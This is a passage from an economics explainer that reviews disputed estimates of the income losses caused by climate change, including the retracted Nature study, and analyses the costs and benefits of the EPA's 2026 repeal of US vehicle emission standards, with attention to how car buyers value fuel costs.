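| Bilal and Känzig, 2026 | world temperature and income | ρ = 2% | over 1,200 |

### World temperature instead of local weather

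The last two rows come from the same model in Bilal and Känzig's *The Macroeconomic Impact of Climate Change* (2026). The rows differ only in which temperature the paper compares with income.

Most earlier studies compared countries within the same year. Suppose the oceans are warm one year, and droughts and storms cut every country's output by 2%. Kenya, which is also unusually hot, loses another 1%. The comparison attributes only that extra 1% to heat, because the 2% loss shared by all countries cancels out. Bilal and Känzig wanted to measure that shared loss.

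They therefore looked at world income after years when the whole planet was warmer than its recent trend, for example because of El Niño, a periodic warming of the Pacific. They used data from 173 countries from 1960 to 2019, and from 43 countries going back to 1860. In the 173-country data, a shock scaled up to 1°C lowered income per person by 14% after six years, with a 95% confidence interval of 6% to 22%. The warmth from such a shock partly fades, so they estimated a larger loss, over 20%, for a permanent rise of 1°C. When they used local temperature instead, the estimated loss was about 3%.

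Years when the planet was warmer also had more extreme heat, drought, wind and rain. Bilal and Känzig attribute about half of the effect to these extremes. Their resulting estimate of the social cost of carbon is above $1,200 a tonne, with a confidence interval of $399 to $2,015.

If the world warms by another 2°C by 2100, they estimate that income per person will be 53% lower than it would be without that warming. If growth without warming were 2% a year, people would be about twice as rich as today instead of four and a half times as rich. They also calculate that the world would already be more than 20% richer if it had not warmed since 1960. They think nobody noticed this loss because it built up slowly amid ordinary booms and recessions.

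A social cost of carbon above $1,200 per tonne would change the politics of climate policy. Bilal and Känzig calculate that, at that level, US policies would pay for themselves even if no other country acted. They cite an average cost of about $80 for each tonne of emissions these policies prevent. If a tonne did $149 of damage worldwide, America's share of the damage would be well below $80, so Americans would pay more than they got back.

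### An error in Uzbekistan

The most prominent high estimate of recent years did not hold up under scrutiny. In April 2024 Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of PIK, the German climate institute, reported in *Nature* that the world was already committed to losing 19% of its income by mid-century, or about $38 trillion a year. They used data on regions within countries, which gave them many more observations than earlier researchers had. Central banks used their results to test how banks would cope with climate change.

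Two critiques appeared in August 2025. In the first, Thomas Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang traced much of the result to data from Uzbekistan. According to PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025), Uzbekistan's figures for 1995 to 1999 used the wrong kind of exchange rate, so income appeared to jump between 1999 and 2000. The original study had projected a 62% loss by 2100, about three times as much as similar studies. Retraction Watch (2025) reports that the projection came close to earlier estimates when Uzbekistan was excluded.

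In the second critique, *Spatial correlation in economic analysis of climate change*, Schötz (2025) points out that adding regions provides much new information only if they vary independently. If every region of a country booms and slumps together, twenty regions provide little more information than one. After controlling for everything in the model, he found an average correlation of 0.65 between regions of the same country.

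For a simple average of n observations with a correlation of c between each pair, the effective number of independent observations is n/(1 + (n − 1)c). Twenty regions with a correlation of 0.65 are therefore equivalent to 20/(1 + 19 × 0.65), or about 1.5, independent regions. Kotz, Levermann and Wenz had treated different regions as independent, so they had far less information than they supposed. When Schötz corrected for this, their results were no longer statistically significant.

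Kotz and his co-authors fixed the data, added controls and allowed for correlation between places up to 500 kilometres apart. Their central estimate fell only from 19% to 17%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. They also lowered their estimate of the chance that damage by mid-century would exceed the cost of limiting warming, from 99% to 91%. *Nature* judged the changes too large for a correction and retracted the article on 3 December 2025. PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025) announced that the team would submit a new version.

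Retraction Watch reports that Schötz, who also works at PIK, does not think the new version solves the problem he raised, because regions in the same economy can be correlated however far apart they are. The authors replied that the correlations fade with distance. But in Schötz's figures for the original model, regions of the same country more than 1,000 kilometres apart had an average correlation of 0.66, no lower than closer regions. The range of 6–31% is therefore probably still too narrow.

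### Rwanda in a hot year

Finbar Curtin and Matthew Burgess of the University of Wyoming raised a wider challenge in April 2026 in *The empirically inscrutable climate-economy relationship*. They repeated three well-known studies and tested how far the results depended on the researchers' choices. One was a 2015 article by Marshall Burke, Hsiang and Edward Miguel, which projected that unchecked warming would cut world income per person by 23% by 2100. The others were a 2021 study by Matthew Kahn and colleagues and the study by Bilal and Känzig.

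A few extreme years can dominate the results of such studies. Suppose a researcher compares 50 hot years with 50 cold years, and growth is 2% in every year except one hot year, when a civil war cuts output by 50%. Average growth in hot years is then 0.96%, so heat appears to reduce growth by more than a percentage point, even though it did not cause the war.

In a thread on X, Curtin noted that Rwanda's genocide happened in a hot year and that Armenia's economy collapsed with the Soviet Union in a cold one. Removing six of the more than 6,000 observations in the study by Burke and his co-authors reduced the estimated effect by about a quarter. Schötz, Hassel and Otto, in *Statistical learning for climate-GDP panels*, also found that the common methods are sensitive to outliers.

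Curtin and Burgess think a deeper problem would remain even if researchers dropped outliers. The effect of heat differs between countries, and it changes as people get richer and buy air conditioning. El Salvador, a tropical service economy, has the same average temperature as Iraq, a desert oil state. No country has enough years of data for a separate estimate at each stage of its development, so researchers have to pool countries and decades and assume that heat affects them in similar ways.

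Bilal and Känzig avoid some of these comparisons, but their main data contain only 60 yearly readings of world temperature, which all 173 countries share. Curtin says the results from these data are sensitive to how one treats El Niño. Because El Niño also affects rainfall and storms, a tenth of a degree of warming from it may not do the same harm as a tenth of a degree from carbon dioxide. Bilal and Känzig had reported similar results without El Niño, but they ran that check before the new critique appeared. Curtin found the results from the longer data more robust, but those data leave out many of the countries most exposed to the climate.

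This makes $1,200 a tonne a weak basis for policy for now, though it does not show that the true figure is low. The idea that comparisons within a year miss worldwide damage is sound, but 60 years of data, or even 160, may be too few to measure that damage well.

### What survives the criticism

Pielke goes further in *Cargo Cult Climate Economics*, suggesting that if *Nature* was right to retract one article, hundreds of others are open to the same objection. He also criticizes Bilal and Känzig because their estimate falls from $1,200 to $149 when they use local temperatures. But they reported that comparison themselves, and the main purpose of their article is to explain the difference.

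Pielke also links the official US values of $51 and $190 to the disputed studies of temperature and income. The models behind the $51 value predate the 2015 study he names. Two of the EPA's three methods add up separate kinds of damage and don't depend on how a whole economy's income responds to heat, so an error in Uzbekistan's national income data would not have affected them. These two methods have other weaknesses, because researchers also estimate deaths and harvests from weather data and must assume how people will adapt.

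EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* also defends the field, reporting that the institute's own projections used different data and gave losses of the same order of magnitude as the retracted article. Uzbekistan therefore cannot be the only source of large estimates. This evidence does less to address the problems that Curtin and Burgess describe, because researchers who make the same assumptions can make the same error even with different data. The Regulatory Review's *Economists Still Agree on Climate Change* (2026) recommends using a pool of estimates instead of a single study, and notes that common methods leave out some kinds of harm, such as deaths from wildfire smoke.

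Curtin and Burgess write that their analysis "does not dismiss the existence of a negative carbon externality", and they want officials to stop treating a single preferred estimate as definitive. Jabusch likewise argues in ProMarket that readers who took the article as proof that climate damage is small misread it.

Uncertainty about warming can strengthen the case for acting. If damage rises with the square of warming, 3°C of warming for certain does 9 units of harm, while an even chance of 2°C or 4°C does 10 on average. Officials also can't avoid putting a value on climate damage, because leaving it out values it at zero, as with passive use.

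The choice matters more for some rules than for others. A rule that prevents emissions at $30 a tonne is worthwhile at every value in the table except the first. A rule that costs $100 a tonne is worthwhile on Rennert and colleagues' figures if officials discount at 2%, but not if they discount at 3%. More data on hot years would not settle that case, because the damage is the same at both rates and only the weight given to future damage differs.

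## Cars, fuel costs and the 2026 repeal of US emission standards

In February 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) repealed all its limits on greenhouse gases from American cars, vans and trucks. To meet the limits, carmakers had been fitting fuel-saving technology and selling more electric vehicles, which cost more to build but less to run. Whether the repeal is a gain therefore depends on how buyers weigh fuel bills against a car's price, whether those who give fuel little weight are making a mistake, and how much harm another tonne of carbon dioxide does to everyone else. The EPA put the gain at up to $1 trillion. *Losing the Endangerment Finding* (2026), by economists at the Washington research institute Resources for the Future, puts the loss from cars and light trucks alone at $700 billion or more.

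### EPA's four results

In a fact sheet, EPA (2026) advertised savings of over $1.3 trillion. This is the present value, at a 3% discount rate, of what carmakers and drivers would no longer spend on vehicle technology ($1.09 trillion) and charging equipment ($200 billion) between 2027 and 2055. It leaves out the cost of the extra fuel that less efficient vehicles burn. EPA's economists did count fuel in the impact analysis for *Rescission of the Greenhouse Gas Endangerment Finding* (2026), where they calculated the net gain in four ways.

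| Oil price | Fuel counted | Savings (billion dollars) | Costs | Net gain at 3% | Net gain at 7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Official forecast | Vehicle's whole life | 1,290 | 1,470 | −180 | 89 |
| Low | Vehicle's whole life | 1,340 | 1,090 | 250 | 320 |
| Official forecast | First 2.5 years | 1,290 | 500 | 790 | 600 |
| Low | First 2.5 years | 1,340 | 420 | 920 | 680 |

The gain of $1 trillion is the last row's figure, rounded up. In the first row, the repeal costs more than it saves. Dena Adler and Kate Welty, two New York University lawyers, stress this result in *EPA’s Repeal of the Endangerment Finding Will Cost Society* (The Regulatory Review, 2026).

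Whether a car owner gains or loses by going without a fuel-saving technology can depend on how many years of savings are counted. Suppose the technology adds $1,500 to the price of a car and saves $300 of fuel a year for 15 years. At a 3% discount rate, the savings are worth about $3,600 when the car is new, so an owner who has to go without the technology loses about $2,100. If only the first 2.5 years are counted, the savings are worth $750, and she is $750 better off without it.

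The first row probably overstates the loss, though. EPA assumed that petrol would cost about 75 cents a gallon more in 2050 after the repeal. It took that figure from a forecast that also removes other policies, including separate federal fuel-economy rules, so part of the extra fuel bill comes from changes that this repeal did not make. The low-price rows probably understate the loss. They assume oil at $47 a barrel instead of $91, and Resources for the Future notes that EPA's fuel prices don't reflect the Iran war.

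EPA wrote in the rule itself, published under the same title, that it had not relied on any part of the economic analysis. It said it was repealing the standards because the Clean Air Act does not let it regulate vehicles to address global climate change. Opponents soon asked a federal appeals court to review the repeal, according to Mondaq's *EPA Withdraws Endangerment Finding, Rescinds Vehicle GHG Emission Standards*.

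### A rival calculation

The table shows two of EPA's estimates alongside the one from Resources for the Future. All three use a 3% discount rate. EPA's estimates cover every kind of road vehicle from 2027 to 2055, while the Resources for the Future estimate covers only cars and light trucks from 2026 to 2050.

| Effect of the repeal (billion dollars) | EPA, lifetime fuel | EPA, 2.5 years of fuel | Resources for the Future |
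|---|---|---|---|
| Gains apart from fuel | 1,290 | 1,290 | 1,581 |
| Fuel and other running costs | −1,470 | −500 | −887 |
| Climate damage | no value given | no value given | −1,400 |
| Local air pollution | no value given | no value given | left for a later study |
| Net gain | −180 | 790 | −710 |

The $1,581 billion consists of $717 billion for buyers, mainly from lower car prices, and $864 billion in extra profit for carmakers. EPA assumed that carmakers passed the whole cost of the standards on to buyers. In Resources for the Future's model, carmakers absorbed much of that cost, so they gain the most from the repeal. Buyers save on car prices but lose more on fuel, and end up $170 billion worse off.

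Without climate damage, the same figures show a gain of $694 billion, even though they count fuel costs over a vehicle's whole life. The reported loss would disappear if climate damage were half as large, and published estimates of the social cost of carbon differ by much more than a factor of two. Resources for the Future writes that the repeal will cost "Americans" over $700 billion, but the social cost of carbon normally covers damage worldwide, so much of the loss would fall on people in other countries. Counting only damage inside the United States, as the first Trump administration did, would probably produce a gain from the same model.

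The model assumes that carmakers will not go back to less efficient designs than they sold in 2025. Its builders think this assumption may instead make the estimated cost of the repeal too low.

### Emissions without a price

EPA estimated that the repeal would add a total of 8.3 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent by 2055, but it gave these emissions no dollar value. It argued in the rule that even ending the emissions of every vehicle in the country would change global temperature and sea level by less than the margin of error in measuring them.

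By climate scientists' usual rule of thumb, 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions warm the planet by only about 0.004°C. But with the damage function that Nordhaus used around 2017, another 0.004°C in a world that is already 2°C warmer would cost a $100 trillion world economy nearly $4 billion a year, and the warming would last for centuries. Almost any single source of carbon dioxide causes too little warming to measure, so the same argument could be used to excuse nearly all of them.

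EPA's own figures allow a rough estimate of how much the omission matters. Counting 2.5 years of fuel costs, the repeal is a net gain only if each tonne of emissions does less than about $95 of damage (the $790 billion gain divided by 8.3 billion tonnes). This estimate ignores two effects that partly offset each other, since later emissions count for less but a tonne does more damage as the world gets warmer and richer. The last two official US values for damage per tonne were $51 and $190, so the repeal is a gain at the first value and a loss at the second. If fuel costs are counted over the vehicle's whole life and oil prices follow the official forecast, the repeal is a net loss even without counting carbon damage.

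EPA also stopped putting a dollar value on fine particles and ozone, the main local pollutants. It argued that its earlier estimates had given the public a false sense of precision, because researchers are unsure how deadly low concentrations are and because an average value per ton hides differences between places. Those uncertainties are real and also affected Muller and colleagues' study of soot damage. But EPA's specific complaint was that it used to publish single figures instead of ranges, and it could have fixed that by publishing ranges.

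The repeal's effect on local pollution is disputed. EPA expects only "marginal and incidental" effects, because separate limits on these pollutants remain in force. Adler and Welty estimate over 2,500 early deaths and a million extra asthma attacks a year. At $6 million a death, the value Muller and colleagues used for an average worker, the deaths alone would cost $15 billion a year. A November instalment of Resources for the Future's *Losing the Endangerment Finding* estimates that the repeals for cars and power stations together would do about $780 billion of damage through local air pollution. It also notes that EPA announced plans in May 2026 to reconsider the separate limits on local pollutants from cars.

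The law may allow the omission. Jeffrey Holmstead ran EPA's air office under President George W. Bush. In WBHM's *The EPA is changing how it considers the costs and benefits*, he says that the agency has to consider health benefits but that no court has told it how. He adds that a sophisticated cost-benefit analysis has to try to express both costs and benefits in money.

### What petrol prices do to car prices

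The choice of 2.5 years causes the largest difference between EPA's own results. To judge that choice, we need to know how much weight buyers give to fuel costs. Economists have mostly measured this by tracking car prices when fuel costs change. Suppose two used cars each have ten years left, and the first burns 500 gallons a year and the second 300. If petrol rises by a dollar a gallon and people expect the increase to last, the first car's remaining fuel costs will rise by $2,000 more than the second's (ignoring discounting). Buyers are counting all of that extra cost if the first car's price falls by $2,000 relative to the second's, and half of it if the price falls by $1,000.

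Busse, Knittel and Zettelmeyer (2013), in *Are Consumers Myopic?*, used US sales of new and used cars from 1999 to 2008 to work out the discount rate at which buyers would be counting fuel costs in full. The rates were similar to the interest rates people paid on car loans, so the researchers saw little evidence of short-sightedness. Allcott and Wozny (2014) studied used cars over the same years. They found that buyers acted as if a dollar of future fuel was worth 76 cents, assuming buyers expected petrol prices to follow the oil futures market. The figure was 55 cents assuming buyers expected the current price to last.

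In a 2023 article, Benjamin Leard, Joshua Linn and Yichen Christy Zhou studied what happened when carmakers added new engine technology to models sold between 2009 and 2014. They found that buyers would pay 54 cents for each dollar of fuel saved.

In *Consumer myopia in vehicle purchases*, Gillingham, Houde and van Benthem (2019) studied how car prices changed after Hyundai and Kia had to correct overstated fuel economy ratings on 1.6 million vehicles. The cars themselves stayed the same, so if buyers had counted fuel costs in full, prices should have dropped by the whole of the newly revealed fuel cost. They dropped by only 15 to 38 cents for each dollar (16 to 39 cents in the version published in 2021).

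| Study | Cars | What changed | Main estimate | At a discount rate of 6–7% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Busse and colleagues | New and used, 1999–2008 | Petrol price | Little undervaluation | 62–100% |
| Allcott and Wozny | Used, 1999–2008 | Petrol price | 76% | 55–76% |
| Leard, Linn and Zhou | New, 2009–2014 | Engine technology | 54% | 77% |
| Gillingham and colleagues | New Hyundais and Kias, 2011–2014 | Fuel ratings | 16–39% | 18–46% |

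The last column, taken from a comparison in EPA's analysis, shows that some of the disagreement is about discounting. Leard, Linn and Zhou used a rate of only 1.3%, which makes future savings look large, so buyers seem to give them too little weight. At 7%, their result resembles the two earlier ones. They chose a low rate because most buyers could borrow at 3% or less at the time, but it would be too low for someone paying off a credit card at 20%.

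The Hyundai and Kia result is still much lower. Buyers may pay more attention to petrol prices, which they see often, than to a rating on a label. Some may also have suspected that the old ratings were too good. If so, they learned little from the correction, and the study makes them look more careless than they were.

Buyers of old cars seem to give fuel costs the least weight, 26 to 30% in two of the studies EPA reviewed. Leard, Linn and Katalin Springel later found that poorer households undervalue fuel more than richer ones. This could be a mistake, or families who can barely afford a car may be unable to pay more now to save on fuel later.

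### Miles per gallon

People tend to judge fuel savings by the rise in miles per gallon, which is a well-documented mistake. For a car driven 10,000 miles a year, going from 10 to 20 miles per gallon saves 500 gallons a year, while going from 25 to 50 saves only 200. Richard Larrick and Jack Soll reported in *Science* in 2008 that the second change tends to look better to people. People judged the savings much more accurately when the researchers gave them gallons per 100 miles, which shows the first change as a drop from 10 to 5 and the second as a drop from 4 to 2.

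This illusion leads buyers to undervalue improvements to the least efficient vehicles and overvalue improvements to efficient ones. It suggests that the size of the mistake varies with the car, but it can't explain why buyers would undervalue fuel costs in general.

### Dislike or mistake?

Suppose a buyer refuses to pay $1,500 for technology that would save her $3,600 in fuel. When EPA counts only 2.5 years of savings, it assumes that she has good reasons to refuse. On this view, the technology has drawbacks that she minds as much as losing $2,850, so it is worth only $750 to her. The engine may be less powerful, or the car may be electric and she may have nowhere to charge it. An engineer who compares only the price and the fuel bill would miss these drawbacks.

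Good evidence supports this argument. When standards stay the same, carmakers tend to use better engines to add power instead of saving fuel. Leard, Linn and Zhou found that buyers would pay about three times as much for better performance as for a comparable gain in fuel economy. They calculated that buyers are slightly worse off if better fuel economy means less power, even though buyers undervalue fuel savings. In two experiments reported in 2019, Allcott and Christopher Knittel gave new-car buyers information about fuel costs, which hardly changed what they bought. If ignorance or inattention were the main problem, the information should have had a larger effect. Buyers also differ, and someone who drives 3,000 miles a year is right to ignore a technology that pays off for the average driver.

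An appendix to EPA's *Draft Regulatory Impact Analysis* (2025) used revealed preference to estimate the cost of compliance from the price of credits, which carmakers that beat the standards could sell to those that fell short. It drew a straight line through the costs at two points in the past and extended it to the 2024 standards, which gave about $18,000 a vehicle. The White House's regulatory office had inserted the appendix in the last days of the review, according to E&E News' *5 highlights in EPA’s big climate rollback*. Linn, Leard and colleagues' *Comment on the Reconsideration of 2009 Endangerment Finding* (2025) repeated the calculation with newer, lower credit prices and got $1,800 to $3,600. The final analysis has no such appendix and puts the cost of the technology at about $2,300 to $2,400 a vehicle in its main scenarios.

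Linn and Leard also say that EPA misread their research. A buyer who counts 54% of the fuel savings is counting about seven years of them, while a limit of 2.5 years corresponds to about 20%. The worked example is consistent with this, since seven years of savings at $300 a year are worth about $1,900 of the $3,600. They also argue that drawbacks of the technology can't justify cutting the figure to 20%, because the 54% already allows for them. It measures what people paid for real cars with the technology fitted, and they would have paid less if they had disliked it.

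The 2.5-year figure comes from what carmakers have told EPA and from surveys of drivers. Linn and colleagues point out that this evidence seems to predate the spread of electric cars, so it can't be used to measure how much buyers dislike them. They prefer to model the drawbacks directly. In one simulation of tightening the standards since 2012, buyers gained $32 billion when carmakers could trade power for fuel economy and all fuel savings counted, but appeared to lose $128 billion when a short payback period stood in for the lost power. In a later study of the repeal, Resources for the Future put the cost to consumers of buying vehicles they would not have chosen at $114 billion, compared with the $665 billion implied by EPA's method.

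These researchers are defending their own work with their own model, and their results are mixed. The 2023 article found that trading power for fuel economy slightly harmed buyers, while the later study with Springel found that tighter standards had helped them. But the Hyundai and Kia study shows another problem with EPA's shortcut. EPA notes that this study implies a payback period of a little under three years, close to its own assumption. Yet only the label changed in that case, so drawbacks of the technology can't explain why buyers reacted so little. If buyers failed to notice the correction or misjudged what it meant, the later fuel bills are a real loss to them and belong in the calculation.

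EPA also counted only 2.5 years of fuel savings for lorries. Elsewhere in the analysis, it assumed that haulage firms would consider technology that takes up to ten years to pay for itself, because fuel is a large part of their costs. It is hard to see why these firms would ignore fuel savings after 2.5 years.

EPA describes the two methods as bounds, without presenting 2.5 years as the right answer, and considers inattention and hidden drawbacks both likely. The evidence on petrol cars suggests a figure closer to the whole-life bound. There is much less evidence on electric cars, because most of the studies compare one petrol car with another.

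### A tax on harm to others and to oneself

If some buyers do overlook fuel costs, they ignore both the external cost of an inefficient car and an internality, which is a cost that people impose on themselves through a mistaken choice. The worker who kept putting off joining her pension plan imposed an internality on her older self.

A tax can in principle correct both. Suppose a carmaker sells a model with or without the fuel-saving technology. The thirsty version does $600 more damage to other people over its life, and the government charges a tax of t dollars on it. A buyer who is just undecided between the two must think that, apart from the tax, the thirsty version is worth t dollars more to her. If she is overlooking m dollars of fuel, it is really worth only t − m more. When she switches to the efficient version, she gives up t − m and other people gain $600. The switch is worthwhile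 as long as 600 + m is more than t, so the government should raise the tax until

t = external cost + average mistake of undecided buyers

Only undecided buyers count, because a small change in the tax doesn't affect what anyone else buys.

If every buyer overlooked $1,000 of fuel costs, a tax of $1,600 would lead them all to the right choice. If instead half of the undecided buyers overlook nothing and the other half overlook $2,000, the average is the same and $1,600 is still the best single tax, but it is too high for the first group and too low for the second. An attentive woman who tows a trailer may value the less efficient version's extra power at $1,200, after allowing for fuel. She should buy it, because that is more than the $600 of damage it does, but the tax puts her off. An inattentive man who thinks the less efficient version is worth $1,900 more to him than the efficient one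 will buy it despite the tax, although it is really worth $100 less to him and also does $600 of damage.

As with the tax on umbrellas, the loss grows with the square of the error in the tax if buyers' tastes are evenly spread. A tax of $600, which covers only the external cost, is right for attentive buyers and $2,000 too low for the others. A tax of $1,600 is $1,000 too high for attentive buyers and $1,000 too low for the others, which halves the total loss. In a 2020 general theory of taxes for people who make mistakes, Emmanuel Farhi and Xavier Gabaix showed that a direct limit on quantities can do better than a tax if people differ a lot in their mistakes but little in what they really want.

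What the government taxes also matters. Allcott, Sendhil Mullainathan and Dmitry Taubinsky pointed out in 2014 that people who ignore fuel costs when they buy a car will also ignore a tax on fuel. If a petrol tax adds $1,000 to a car's lifetime running costs, a buyer who counts all her fuel costs will treat it like a $1,000 increase in the car's price. A buyer who counts 54% of them will treat it like a $540 increase, and one who never thinks about fuel won't respond at all. A petrol tax high enough to influence inattentive buyers would therefore be too high for those who already count their fuel costs. It would also discourage worthwhile journeys, because drivers notice the price of petrol when they fill up, even if they ignored it when they bought the car.

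Allcott and his co-authors therefore recommended both a petrol tax and a subsidy for efficient cars that every buyer sees in the price. Because the subsidy already reduces some petrol use, the best petrol tax will often be lower than the external cost. But if a carbon tax is the only measure available, it does more good than the usual theory predicts, because it corrects some buyers' mistakes as well as reducing emissions. In their simulations of the car market, correcting these mistakes could more than double the gain from the tax.

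### What standards can do

The standards that EPA repealed worked partly like such a subsidy. Each carmaker had to meet an average emissions standard across all the vehicles it sold, or buy credits from a company such as Tesla that had done better than required. A carmaker could improve its average by charging less for efficient models and more for inefficient ones, a price difference that even buyers who never think about fuel would notice. It could also fit fuel-saving technology to most of its cars, which left lower fuel costs for buyers to overlook.

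In the example, a typical driver whose car has to include the technology gains $2,100, whether or not she thought about fuel. But a retired man who drives a fifth as far saves only $60 a year, or about $720 in total, so he loses almost $800. Averaging across each company's fleet reduces this problem, because carmakers can still sell some cars without the technology.

Standards have drawbacks that a petrol tax avoids. People drive a little more when each mile costs less, which adds to congestion and noise. Standards also make new cars more expensive, which encourages people to keep their old ones for longer. A petrol tax discourages unnecessary driving and affects every car on the road at once. But it would have to be about $1.70 a gallon to reflect $190 of damage per tonne of carbon dioxide, and voters in France and Canada turned against much smaller charges.
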